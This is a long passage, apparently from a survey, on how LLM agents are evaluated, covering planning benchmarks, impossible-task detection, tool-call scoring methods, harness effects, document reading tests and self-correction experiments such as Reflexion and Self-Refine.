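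The proof shows that a suitable agent exists, but not that ReAct or any other existing design behaves like it. It also compares only the information available, not differences in wording, which can affect language models. In one server task, the offline text named the server that should end up with all the traffic. In the online overview, the goal was to have the traffic on one server "if possible" and the other server off. These goals are equivalent when there are two servers, but the online agent has to work that out. Differences like this could explain part of the gap.

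Checking the state too rarely can't explain the whole gap, because offline planners never check it. In such a predictable world, an ideal agent could keep track of the state without looking. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents more likely committed to actions before they had a complete plan and were too confident about the state. That seems plausible, but a direct test would have to make the same agents write a full plan first and then check whether they followed it.

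Adding a critic, which used a second call to the same model to review each proposed action, didn't help. Agents with a critic attempted impossible actions about as often as those without one, and 15% of their runs on solvable tasks used up the allowed calls, compared with 0.6% for plain ReAct. The critic had only the information the agent had. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend blocking impossible actions with a validator, although they didn't test whether agents would then recover.

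### Why the two studies agree

One study found that language models rival the best planners and the other found that they mostly fail, mainly because the studies tested different models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 2.0 models, none of which had training in long reasoning. They chose these models because other researchers had designed the prompting methods for models of this kind. Their results are therefore evidence against claims made for the methods, but they don't show that the best current models plan badly. Corrêa and colleagues also found that older models did poorly, with GPT-4.1 solving fewer than 6% of their tasks.

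The studies also tested only some of the same properties. Corrêa and colleagues gave credit only for complete, valid plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 solutions are strong evidence that it can choose possible actions and reach a goal, but they are not evidence of whether it looks before acting or recognises an impossible task.

In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), all 12 models scored higher when choosing the next few actions than when writing a whole plan. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 57.6% on next actions and 19.5% on whole plans. In the next-action test, a model receives the record of a run so far and predicts only the next one to three actions, so its mistakes can't build up as they can in a long Tower of Hanoi solution. A model could score high on this test and still have a low success rate in full runs, so these results are compatible with the finding that agents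 do worse online.

### Impossible goals

The agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised that the task was impossible in only 32 of 360 runs on impossible tasks, or 8.9%. Thirteen of those 32 were offline runs on the same task, in which a robot had no working gripper. But the agents falsely claimed that a task was impossible in only 1 of the 1,440 runs on solvable tasks. We need both figures because an agent that called every task impossible would recognise all the impossible ones, just as the idle agent on τ-bench passed tasks that called for a refusal.

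In 2024, o1-preview recognised 27% of impossible Blocksworld tasks. Later models do better, but very unevenly. Sun and colleagues made 400 impossible tasks in four ways, and these are the shares that three models from 2025 refused:

| Why the task is impossible | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements conflict | 80% | 65% | 72% |
| Information is missing | 40% | 43% | 19% |
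| A necessary tool is missing | 75% | 65% | 16% |
| The model can't access an image | 89% | 16% | 53% |

Claude detected most tasks with conflicting requirements but few with missing tools, and Gemini failed to detect most tasks with inaccessible images. How often a model detects one kind of impossible task is therefore weak evidence of how often it detects the others.

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on tasks with missing tools. They had three models solve ordinary tasks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the resulting tasks and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 73.9%. The rates may be higher in ordinary use, because the researchers told each model to decide whether the task was feasible before starting.

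The tasks were also not provably impossible, because three models may all use the same tool even though another route exists. People who checked a sample of 283 tasks confirmed that about 94% were impossible, so a few of the decisions to continue that were marked wrong may have been right. Some models gave correct answers without the tools they should have needed, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that the models had learned the datasets. In a formal task, a program can determine whether a solution exists by searching every reachable state, at least when there aren't too many.

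### What exact rules leave out

All the formal tasks in these studies take place in a predictable world where the agent can know everything relevant and nobody else interferes. A real truck can break down on the way to London, and a good plan would include what to do if that happens. A fixed list of three actions can't include this contingency, so a validator could accept a plan that a sensible driver would reject as too fragile. Extensions of the formal language can describe chance and hidden facts, but these results don't show how well agents would handle them.

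Goals are often vague as well. In Blocksworld the prompt includes every rule, but in TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip requests, the agent has to infer some requirements from the traveller's request and from common sense. *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 met all the requirements in only 15.6% of cases. That figure is old, but a newer model would still have to work out what counts as a good trip.

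A language model can translate a request into PDDL and leave the planning to a conventional planner, as La Malfa and colleagues did. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested the translation step on informal goals written by people who test video games. All six models translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best reached 96%. Some of the errors came from ambiguous wording. After such an error, the planner may find a valid plan for something the user didn't ask for, and the validator will accept it.

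A valid plan doesn't show how the model found it. Xie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-7B, on solved Blocksworld tasks and then removed the descriptions of the rules from its prompt. It solved 45.4% of new tasks with or without the descriptions. It had evidently learned the rules, or some substitute for them, during training, and made no measurable use of the descriptions in the prompt. If someone changed a rule in the prompt, such a model might well keep planning with the old one.

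Most of what agents do has no formal model. Someone could write one for the flight task, with reading fare rules, searching for flights and changing the booking as actions. The validator would then reject the agent's mistaken $110 booking only if the model included both the $40 fee in the cost of a change and the $100 limit in the goal.

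## Testing tool use and the reading of documents

Search engines and booking systems usually come with at most a short description and lack the exact rules that a validator needs. Researchers therefore need other ways to decide whether an agent used them well.

### The parts of a tool call

An agent can go wrong at several points when it uses a tool. The flight task has an example of each:

| Part | In the flight task |
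|---|---|
| Decide whether to use a tool | Look up the change fee instead of guessing it |
| Choose the tool | Open the fare rules, not the seat map |
| Fill in the arguments | Give the right booking code |
| Interpret the result | See that the $40 fee comes on top of the fare difference |
| Combine calls | Use the fee and the fares together before changing the booking |

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe the best-known test of these parts of tool use. A model receives a request and descriptions of functions, and has to correctly write one call, several calls or none, as the request requires. The best models did very well on single requests but had more trouble with memory and long tasks.

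Several models in 2026 still scored lower on conversations with several turns than on single requests. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran four models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) in a single harness. Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.1% on one set of single requests and 57.5% on conversations with several turns, while GPT-5-mini scored 54.8% and 27.3%. Version 4 of the benchmark added web search, memory and sensitivity to formats, according to the page for its software (Gorilla, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*). In October 2026, LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, listed 56 model variants for that version, the best of which scored 77.5.

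BFCL tests whether a model can tell when to use a tool. Some requests fit one of the functions, so the model should call it, and others fit none, so it should not call any. As with impossible planning tasks, a tester needs both scores. In the runs by Zhu, Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 75.0% on the first kind of request and 74.5% on the second, while Qwen3-235B scored 37.5% and 62.7%. However, every score they report for the first kind is a multiple of 1/16, so there were probably only 16 such requests.

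Sometimes an agent should ask the user for more information. According to the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), the When2Call benchmark includes this as a third option. T-Eval divides tool use into planning, reasoning, retrieval, understanding, instruction following and review. Scoring these separately can help a developer find an agent's weak parts, but an agent that does well on every part may still fail when it has to combine them.

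### Three ways to score a call

The simplest way to score a tool call is to compare it with the expected one. BFCL does this by converting both calls into syntax trees, structured representations of the function and its arguments, and comparing the trees. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), which uses the benchmark, explains that this comparison allows differences in formatting and argument order but requires types to match, so a number in quotation marks would be marked wrong if the function expects a plain number.

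The second way to test tool use is to run the call and check the result. The third is to let the agent finish and check the state of the environment. τ-bench checks the state at the end of a conversation. EvalScope's guide *BFCL v3* says that BFCL checks it after each turn of its longer tasks.

These methods can disagree about a single call. A sample question in UK Government BEIS's *BFCL*, the documentation for another version of the test, has this expected answer:

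`calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`

The expected call, with k=5 and p=0.6, computes the chance of exactly 5 successes in 20 tries when each try succeeds 60% of the time. If a model writes k=15 and p=0.4 instead, the result is still about 0.0013, because 5 successes in 20 tries are the same event as 15 failures. A check that matches the model's call against the expected one would reject it, while a check that runs the call and compares results would accept it, provided that it tolerates a rounding difference in the last digit.

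A test that runs an agent's tool call and checks the result can miss a mistake. If the agent asks for the weather in the wrong city and both cities are at 18 degrees, the result is still correct. Testers also can't safely run some calls, such as payments, outside a simulation.

A check of the final state accepts any route to the goal, which is fair to agents that find an unexpected one. But it misses whatever happened on the way, as a run from Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, shows. The agent has to delete a contact:

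1. It tries to delete the contact, but gives a phone number where the tool needs the contact's stored identifier. The tool rejects the call, and nothing changes.
2. It searches for the phone number and gets the identifier.
3. It deletes the contact using the identifier.

The run passes a check of the final state because the contact is gone, but it fails a test that requires every call to be valid.

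Rezaeian and colleagues consider a call executable if the tool is available, the arguments have the right form, any values it needs from earlier calls exist, and the environment's preconditions hold. A program replays each run until it reaches a call that fails one of these conditions. They then compare the share of runs in which every call is executable with the share that succeed.

The difference can be very large. In one harness, the agent first wrote a plan and then followed it without checking it. With GPT-5.4 on 200 BFCL tasks, 94% of runs succeeded, but only 47% had no invalid call. With Llama 4 Maverick, an older open model, just 10 of the 200 runs had no invalid call. All 10 succeeded, but so did 138 of the other 190. If q is the share of runs without an invalid call, s is the success rate of those runs and r is the success rate of the rest, the overall success rate is

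qs + (1 − q)r = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.726 = 0.74.

About 93% of this agent's successes therefore came after an invalid call.

The choice of measure can also change which harness looks best. On ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tools such as contacts and messages, GPT-5.4 succeeded most often when it followed an unchecked plan, completing 69% of runs. When another model call checked the plan first, the success rate fell to 63%, but the share of runs without an invalid call rose from 48% to 94%. A developer would probably prefer the first harness if errors only wasted time, and the second if a wrong call could send money to a stranger.

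Valid calls don't guarantee success either. With plain ReAct on BFCL, 139 of GPT-5.4's 200 runs had no invalid call, and about 17 of those still failed. The flight agent's $110 booking would have been this kind of failure if the agent had typed the code correctly, because the airline's system would accept a change that the user can't afford.

### Twelve calls in a row

An agent that gets 95% of its calls right sounds reliable. But if a task takes twelve calls and errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is

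0.95<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.54.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces τ-Banking, a set of customer-service tasks at an invented bank that need 9.5 tool calls on average and up to 33. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each call right would make 33 correct calls in a row only 18% of the time. To make twelve calls without an error 90% of the time, it would need a 99.1% chance of getting each one right.

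This is the same calculation as for the Tower of Hanoi, and it also assumes that errors are final and independent, but many aren't final. If the agent repairs half of its errors, each step works 97.5% of the time and a chain of twelve steps succeeds 74% of the time.

Errors also tend to cluster. In an extreme case, an agent makes every call correctly on 95% of tasks and every call wrongly on the other 5%. Its success rate is then 95% both for single calls and for chains of twelve.

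*𝜏-knowledge*, a May 2026 update from Sierra, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 37.4% of τ-Banking tasks on the first try and 20.6% in all four of four tries. If it had a 37.4% chance on every task, it would solve only about 2% of them four times in a row, so it must be fairly reliable on some tasks and fail others almost every time. This clustering is across separate runs rather than calls within a run, but it is a good reason to measure success on whole tasks instead of calculating it from the accuracy of single calls.

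### Whether a call was useful

An agent can make a valid tool call that it didn't need. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to detect useful calls without asking a person. It counts a call as useful if the result makes the text that follows easier for the model to predict.

One of their examples is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." Just before "29%", the model could use a calculator to divide 400 by 1400 and get 0.29, which makes the next words much easier to predict.

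To measure this, they take a text x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub> with a possible call at position i and calculate the model's loss, which is higher when it finds the following words more surprising:

L<sub>i</sub>(z) = −Σ<sub>j≥i</sub> w<sub>j−i</sub> log p(x<sub>j</sub> | z, x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>j−1</sub>).

Here z is whatever they put in front of the text, and the weights w shrink to zero after five tokens, so that the call has to help close to where it occurs. L<sup>+</sup> is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L<sup>−</sup> is the smaller of two losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. They keep the call if

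L<sup>−</sup> − L<sup>+</sup> ≥ τ<sub>f</sub>,

where τ<sub>f</sub> is a threshold. Suppose the calculator's result raises the probability of the token "29" from 0.1 to 0.9 and changes nothing else. The first token has a weight of 1/3, so the loss falls by (1/3) × ln 9 ≈ 0.73. The call passes a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 1.0.

The comparison with an unanswered call matters because the wording of a question can hint at its answer. If the model inserts "In which state is Scranton?", those words alone make the name of a state more likely, so only the further improvement from the result counts.

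Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, on texts with the useful calls left in. On three sets of statements with a missing fact, it beat the best model of the same size without tools by 5.2 to 18.6 points. It used a question-answering tool in 98.1% of cases. The software started a call whenever the token that opens one was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, even if others ranked higher. This rule helped the model call tools, although Schick and colleagues describe it as deciding for itself when to do so.

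The criterion suits tools that supply information, but it is a poor measure of tools that change something, because a flight booking is valuable even if the confirmation doesn't help to predict any text. It also measures agreement with the training text, not truth, so a tool that repeats an error in the text would seem useful. Its lasting contribution is the method of testing whether a result mattered by removing it and seeing what changes.

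### Tools with missing descriptions

BFCL gives the model a description of every function, so a high score partly reflects how well the model follows instructions. Real tools often have descriptions that are wrong, vague or missing. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can work out what such tools do by using them.

They distinguish two kinds of opaque tool. Some would be easy to describe properly, but nobody has done so. Others, such as search engines, are so complex that even their developers can't predict every result.

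For the first kind, the names of BFCL functions were replaced with meaningless ones. The hardest version also removed the descriptions and parameter names. Another version kept the description of what each function does but removed everything about its parameters. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored zero on this version because they kept calling the functions without arguments. With complete descriptions, the success rate was 95%.

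Hallinan and colleagues then added a procedure called ToolObserver, in which a model reads the record of the agent's attempts and writes a better description for the next try. This raised the success rate from zero to 86%. In the hardest version, ToolObserver reached 80% with GPT-5, while an earlier method that tests each tool separately reached 44%. The model was able to work out how to call these functions all along, but it would have scored zero in a test without ToolObserver.

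The method worked less well for the second kind of tool. In one chess test, the agent could move pieces only by choosing one of four programs at each turn, each strongest in a different phase of the game. With accurate descriptions of the programs, GPT-5 chose the best one 64.4% of the time. Without them, its rate fell to 23.5%, about the same as random choice. ToolObserver raised this to 40.1%.

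In another test, the agent had to find obscure facts with search tools that each covered a different part of a collection of web pages. When it also had a tool that searched the whole collection, GPT-5 scored 21.8% without tool descriptions, 22.1% with ToolObserver and 27.8% with accurate descriptions. ToolObserver thus closed only 0.3 points of the 6.0-point gap, or 5%, although Hallinan and colleagues say that it recovered a significant part. It is apparently much harder to learn what a search engine is good for than to learn that a function needs two numbers.

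### The same model in another harness

The zero on BFCL came from missing descriptions, but other parts of a harness can affect scores just as much. Zhu, Li and colleagues moved seven agent benchmarks into one harness, kept each benchmark's own definition of success, and compared the results with the benchmarks' reported scores. They tested 15 models in over 400,000 runs.

| Model and tasks | Original harness | Shared harness |
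|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, database tasks | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, live web search | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, τ²-bench retail | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, τ-bench retail | 20.0% | 55.7% |

Some scores rose and others fell, and the last two rows reverse the order of the models. In the database tasks, the original harness required models to write their actions as text in a particular format, while the shared harness used structured tool calls. GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have gained mostly because it made fewer formatting mistakes.

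The shared harness isn't neutral, and Zhu, Li and colleagues don't claim it is. GPT-4o did half as well as its much weaker predecessor, most likely because the harness suits it badly. Agents also had at most 20 steps. Running out of steps made up 24.5% of the failure labels for DeepSeek-V3.2 across the benchmarks, so the limit may explain some of its losses.

One web-search task shows how a harness can determine the outcome. The agent must find out who was headmistress, as of April 2025, of the high school attended by the head coach of the team with the most Olympic titles in women's football. The team is the United States, its coach is Emma Hayes, she attended Parliament Hill School in London, and the headmistress was Sarah Creasey.

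Gemini 2.5 Flash tried this task in BFCL's original harness and in the shared one, with the same search tools and the live web. Both runs began with the same three searches, which led to Emma Hayes. In the original harness, the model answered "I do not know" after three of its 20 steps. In the shared harness, it kept searching and found Sarah Creasey in five steps. The outcome was the same in a second version of the test, which left page extracts out of the search results, although the successful run took eight steps.

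The harnesses differed in at least four ways:

- BFCL's instructions only covered the format of the answer. The shared harness included a worked example with several searches and regularly made the model list what it knew and what was missing.
- The shared harness stored results and errors separately and told the model to try another approach after an error.
- BFCL's instructions gave "I do not know" as an acceptable answer.
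- In BFCL, any plain text ended the run. In the shared harness, the model had to call a special tool to finish.

All four changed together, so the comparison can't show which one mattered. It also covers a single task, chosen as an illustration.

It is unclear whether Gemini had the ability to answer this question. It could do each step, since it did so in the shared harness, but that harness supplied part of the method, including an example of how to chain searches. Stopping with "I do not know" is also reasonable when the instructions allow it. A harness that makes giving up difficult will raise scores on questions that have an answer, but may also produce more guesses on questions that don't.

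A success therefore shows what a model can do with a certain kind of support. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with another harness. Recovery from errors also varied with the harness in tests by Rezaeian and colleagues. On BFCL, GPT-5.4 with plain ReAct made an invalid call in 61 runs and recovered in none. When it followed a plan it had written, it made an invalid call in 106 runs and still succeeded in 88% of them. The two sets of runs contain different errors, so the comparison isn't exact, but these figures don't support a single recovery rate for GPT-5.4.

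Published scores for newer models show similar gaps. Sierra reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of tasks in τ-bench's airline, retail and telecom domains, but GPT-5.4 passed at most 51% of the airline and retail tasks in the harnesses that Rezaeian and colleagues used. A harness can also inflate a score. According to the leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline*, one agent's results were removed in December 2025 because its harness contained examples from the test.

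Anyone who credits a model with an ability should therefore at least name the harness. To compare two models, a tester should run both in several harnesses and check whether the ranking stays the same. If it doesn't, the results apply only to each combination of model and harness and don't show which model is better in general.

### Finding, opening, understanding and relying

Reading a document involves four things that can fail separately. The agent has to find the right text, open it, understand it, and rely on it when it answers or acts. The web-search tasks in *UniACE* include a failure of three of them, all with the live web:

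- **Finding.** A question required the hometown of the fighter Jon Jones. The answer key assumed Rochester, New York, but the search engine gave prominence to Endicott, Jones's birthplace. The agent then looked for the spouse of the wrong mayor.
- **Opening.** Another question asked for the headmaster of Worth School in England. The agent found the right page, but the school's website refused every request to open it.
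- **Relying.** A third question asked for the richest person, according to Forbes, from the country that produces the most expensive tea. The agent correctly identified China, but then trusted an outdated search extract and named Zhong Shanshan instead of Zhang Yiming.

The agent answered all three correctly when given saved copies of the relevant pages. A final score would count the live runs only as three failures, and someone might blame the model's reasoning for all of them.

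Saved copies of web pages raised scores more broadly. On BFCL's web-search tasks, Qwen3-30B scored 24.5% on the live web and 59.0% with saved copies. Part of the gain may come from shorter pages. The live version of one Wikipedia page ran to about 13,000 characters and began with menus and links, while a saved record for the same question had 176 characters. But the saved pages came from the benchmark's own list of sources, which also made the right one easier to find, so the gain doesn't measure how much broken or cluttered pages had lowered the live score.

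*τ-Knowledge* separates finding from the later steps in a more controlled way. Its invented bank has 698 documents about products, internal rules and tools. As in τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated customer and a program checks the final database. Each of the 97 tasks requires about 19 documents on average. Shi and colleagues changed how the agent got them:

| What the agent received | Share of tasks solved |
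|---|---|
| No documents | About 2% (average of all models) |
| All 698 documents in the prompt | About 12% (best models) |
| Tools for searching the documents | 25.5% (best model) |
| Only the documents it needed | 39.7% (best model) |

Finding the right documents was a large part of the difficulty, especially for Claude Opus 4.5. It solved 39.7% of tasks when it was given the documents and at most 24.7% when it had to search for them. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.2 were 32.7% and 25.5%. Claude was therefore better at using the documents, but about as good as GPT-5.2 when it also had to find them.

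The second row is a test of reading long documents. The prompt contains the whole collection, which is about 195,000 tokens long and includes everything the agent needs. GPT-5.2 solved only about 12% of tasks this way, well below its score when given only the right documents. Putting a text in a model's context is therefore poor evidence that the model will use it.

The last row shows that finding documents isn't the only problem, since even the best model failed 60% of tasks when it was given the right ones. It doesn't show how many of those failures came from misunderstanding the documents. The agent also has to talk to the customer and make 9.5 tool calls on average. Even if it understood everything and got 95% of its calls right, it would complete only about 61% of tasks of that length without an error.

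Some of the failures do look like problems of understanding. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and also get a higher credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the order matters, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them. In another task, the bank's system showed that a dispute was still under review. When the customer claimed that the bank had approved everything, many agents paid out the credit without checking.

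Later models did better, and GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% in a setup with several search methods. It made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, so ranking agents by number of searches would have placed the weaker one higher. The need to find and apply documents may also explain why results differ so much across τ-bench's domains, since the older domains mostly give the agent its tools and procedures in advance. In October 2026, LLM Reference's *tau-bench* listed Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 at 94.7% on telecom tasks but 38.1% on banking.

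Scores for research agents depend just as heavily on what counts as success. Zhu, Li and colleagues tested four models on BrowseComp, where each question has a short answer that is very hard to find, and on research tasks from MultiAgentBench, which rates several qualities on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Flash scored 10.3% on BrowseComp and 89.7% on the research tasks, while GPT-5-mini scored 16.7% and 88.0%. A model can therefore write a report that is rated highly even if it would fail to find an obscure fact.

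### Asking without the document

A correct answer is evidence that an agent read a document only if the agent couldn't have answered correctly without it. The simplest control is to ask the same question without providing the document. If the agent does just as well, its score is not evidence of reading.

This is the purpose of the first row in the table from *τ-Knowledge*. The bank doesn't exist, so models can't know its rules from their training. The remaining 2% can be explained by two of the 97 tasks, which check that the agent doesn't make up information missing from the documents. An agent with no documents can pass those.

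The control matters more for real documents. If a user asks about a well-known airline's change fee, a model may open the page but answer with the fee it learned in training, which will be right only until the airline changes the fee.

### Changing a fact

A stronger test is to change a fact in the document and check whether the agent's answer changes to match. In the flight task, the two flights cost $70 and $50 extra, so only the second fits the $100 limit once the $40 fee is added. An agent that always picks the cheapest flight would get this right without reading the document.

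If a tester raises the fee to $60, neither flight fits, and the agent should say so instead of booking. If the fee falls to $20, both fit. An agent that responds correctly to all three versions must have used the fee, or something closely linked to it. The tester should also change an irrelevant detail, such as the baggage allowance, to check that the agent doesn't react to every change.

A changed fact can contradict other documents, and an agent may then have good reason to distrust it. Testers could avoid this by using Shi and colleagues' method. They first made a database of the bank's products and rules, then had language models write the documents from it. A tester could change one value in such a database and regenerate every document that mentions it.

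The question about the richest person in China came close to such a test by accident. With the saved pages, the agent named the person in the Forbes record. On the live web, it followed the same plan, found an extract that named someone else, and gave that name. This is fairly good evidence that it relied on the text, although the searches also differed slightly. The extract was out of date, which shows that relying on a document isn't always good.

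A change tests an agent's understanding better when the agent has to work out the consequences than when it only has to copy a name, which takes little understanding. For example, if the bank dropped its rule about pending disputes, the order of the customer's two requests would no longer matter, and a good agent would stop insisting on that order.

### Checking the citations

Research agents often cite sources for their claims, so a tester can check whether the cited passages support those claims. The tester can measure the share of claims that have a supporting passage and the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. An agent could score well on the second measure by citing a source for one easily supported fact and leaving the rest of its report without sources.

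A page can be genuine and on topic without supporting the agent's claim. In the saved Forbes record that led the agent to Zhang Yiming, he had moved up to second place on a wealth ranking, which doesn't establish that he was the richest person in China. The agent's answer was right, but it would fail a strict check of support if this record were its only source.

The wrong answer from the live web would pass the same citation check, because the outdated extract stated plainly that Zhong Shanshan was the richest. The tester therefore also has to check the answer and the date of the source. A citation check also can't show that the agent relied on the passage, because an agent can answer from memory and look for a citation afterwards. To rule that out, the tester has to remove or change the passage.

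## Experiments on feedback and self-evaluation

Removing a passage from a document shows whether an agent's answer depended on that passage. Researchers can test feedback in the same way, because feedback is also text that the agent may or may not use. But an agent that gets feedback usually also gets another attempt, which might have succeeded without the feedback.

### Kinds of feedback

Feedback can come from several sources, and the flight task could include all of them:

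| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| The environment | The booking record shows a charge of $110 |
| A tool | The change tool returns an error for the mistyped code |
| A person | The user complains about the price |
| Another model | A second model reviews the booking and objects |
| The agent's own critique | The agent rereads its steps and notices that it left out the fee |

Feedback also varies in content. The agent may learn only that the booking is wrong, learn why (the total leaves out the $40 fee), or receive the correct answer (book the flight that costs $50 more). An agent that succeeds after receiving the correct answer has mostly shown that it can follow an instruction.

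Unlike other sources of feedback, the agent's own critique adds no new facts, so it can only help if the agent is better at finding a mistake than at avoiding it.

### The equal-cost test

Suppose an agent has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt. If a checker recognises success, the probability of solving the task within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

If an agent has a 40% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 64% with two attempts and 78% with three. An agent that improves from 40% to 64% after feedback may therefore have gained nothing from the feedback.

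Under a stricter test, an agent counts as using feedback only if it improves more than it would from another attempt without the feedback, given the same resources. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) applies this principle to programs that models repair after a failed test. Resources can be measured in attempts, model calls or tokens, and the choice matters because reading old attempts and comments uses tokens.

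Both groups also need an equally good way to choose among their attempts. In *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026), models wrote queries for a graph database. GPT-4o scored 0.527 with a single attempt and 0.542 when it corrected its queries using the database. When it sampled three queries and the harness kept the first that returned any result, it scored 0.467. A query can return a result and still be wrong, so this is weak evidence against sampling in general.

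### Reflexion and Self-Refine

Two methods from 2023 made self-correction popular. Reflexion, which Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reflexion*, works in four steps:

1. An actor, such as a ReAct agent, attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the trace and the score and writes down what went wrong and what to do differently.
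4. The harness stores this reflection, resets the environment and lets the actor try again with the reflection in its context.

The memory usually holds between one and three reflections. The model's weights never change, so the agent "learns" only through the added text.

In the household game ALFWorld, the evaluator could be a simple rule that stopped an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Reflexion solved 130 of 134 games within 12 trials. Comparison agents also retried after failing but wrote no reflections. They stopped improving after six or seven trials, and Reflexion beat them by 22 percentage points. This comes close to an equal-compute test and is good evidence that the reflections helped, although writing and reading them took extra tokens.

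On HotpotQA, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one. Reflections raised accuracy by 8 points more than showing the agent its last attempt did. But the evaluator could signal when to try again only because it had the correct answers, which a real user wouldn't have.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses three prompts to have one model write an answer, write feedback on it, and rewrite the answer using that feedback. The model repeats the last two steps up to four times, stopping earlier if its feedback indicates that it should. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. It then wrote feedback that the loop was slow and a formula would be better, and rewrote the program to calculate N(N + 1)/2 directly.

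Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 points on average compared with a single answer, but in mathematics they rose by at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematical solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so the feedback rarely identified an error to correct.

Madaan and colleagues also tested rewriting without feedback. When GPT-3.5 generated acronyms, it scored 41.6 with a single answer, 48.0 after rewriting without feedback and 56.4 after rewriting with specific feedback. Rewriting alone accounts for 6.4 of the 14.8 points gained.

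### Being told when an answer is wrong

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much self-correction depended on the answer key. In one version, the harness stopped the model as soon as its answer was correct. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. These are the scores after up to two rounds:

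| Model and test | First answer | Stopped when correct | No outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When an answer key is used to select which answers to revise, a model's score can't fall because its correct answers are left unchanged. Every score fell when the models revised their answers without the key. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

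Even the gains with the answer key may not show correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that knew its first answer was wrong and made two different guesses among the other four would find the right one half the time. This would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved. The same guessing would have raised GPT-4's score to 91.0%, which is higher than the score it achieved.

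Huang and colleagues found two other unfair comparisons. The first involved multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses in total, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. The second involved a weak first prompt for writing a sentence that includes many given words. Self-Refine's developers reported an improvement from 44.0% to 67.0% on this task with seven calls. Huang and colleagues put clearer instructions in the first prompt and got 81.8% with one call. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

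Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, argue that much of the dispute came from researchers asking different questions without saying so. They separate three questions:

| Question | What the experiment needs |
|---|---|
| Can a model correct its best first answer alone? | The same model and information throughout, and a comparison with the first answer |
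| Can it do so with outside information? | The best possible first answer, and a comparison with it |
| Is the final answer better than other methods could produce? | A comparison with strong alternatives, such as voting |

They call a setup unrealistic if it uses information that a real user wouldn't have, such as the answer key. A realistic setup can still be unfair if the first answer is worse than it needed to be. For example, a model might use a search engine only when correcting its answer, although it could have searched before answering. Running a program to find errors is fair, because there is no program to run until the model has written one.

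Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence up to May 2024 that models could correct themselves in general tasks when only prompted to criticize their own answers. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback and on some unusually suitable tasks, such as those where the model can check each part of an answer separately. Large-scale training for self-correction also helped.

### Trying again without looking back

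Reliable feedback is easy to get in programming because a test can show what a program got wrong. To test whether this information helps, Verma had three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each try 378 small programming tasks, with up to eight retries after a failure. A blind retry repeated the original prompt. A placebo retry added the failed program and a notice that it was wrong. The other two kinds of retry added the test output, either alone or with an instruction to diagnose the error first.

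| Share of tasks solved | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Blind retry | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Placebo | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
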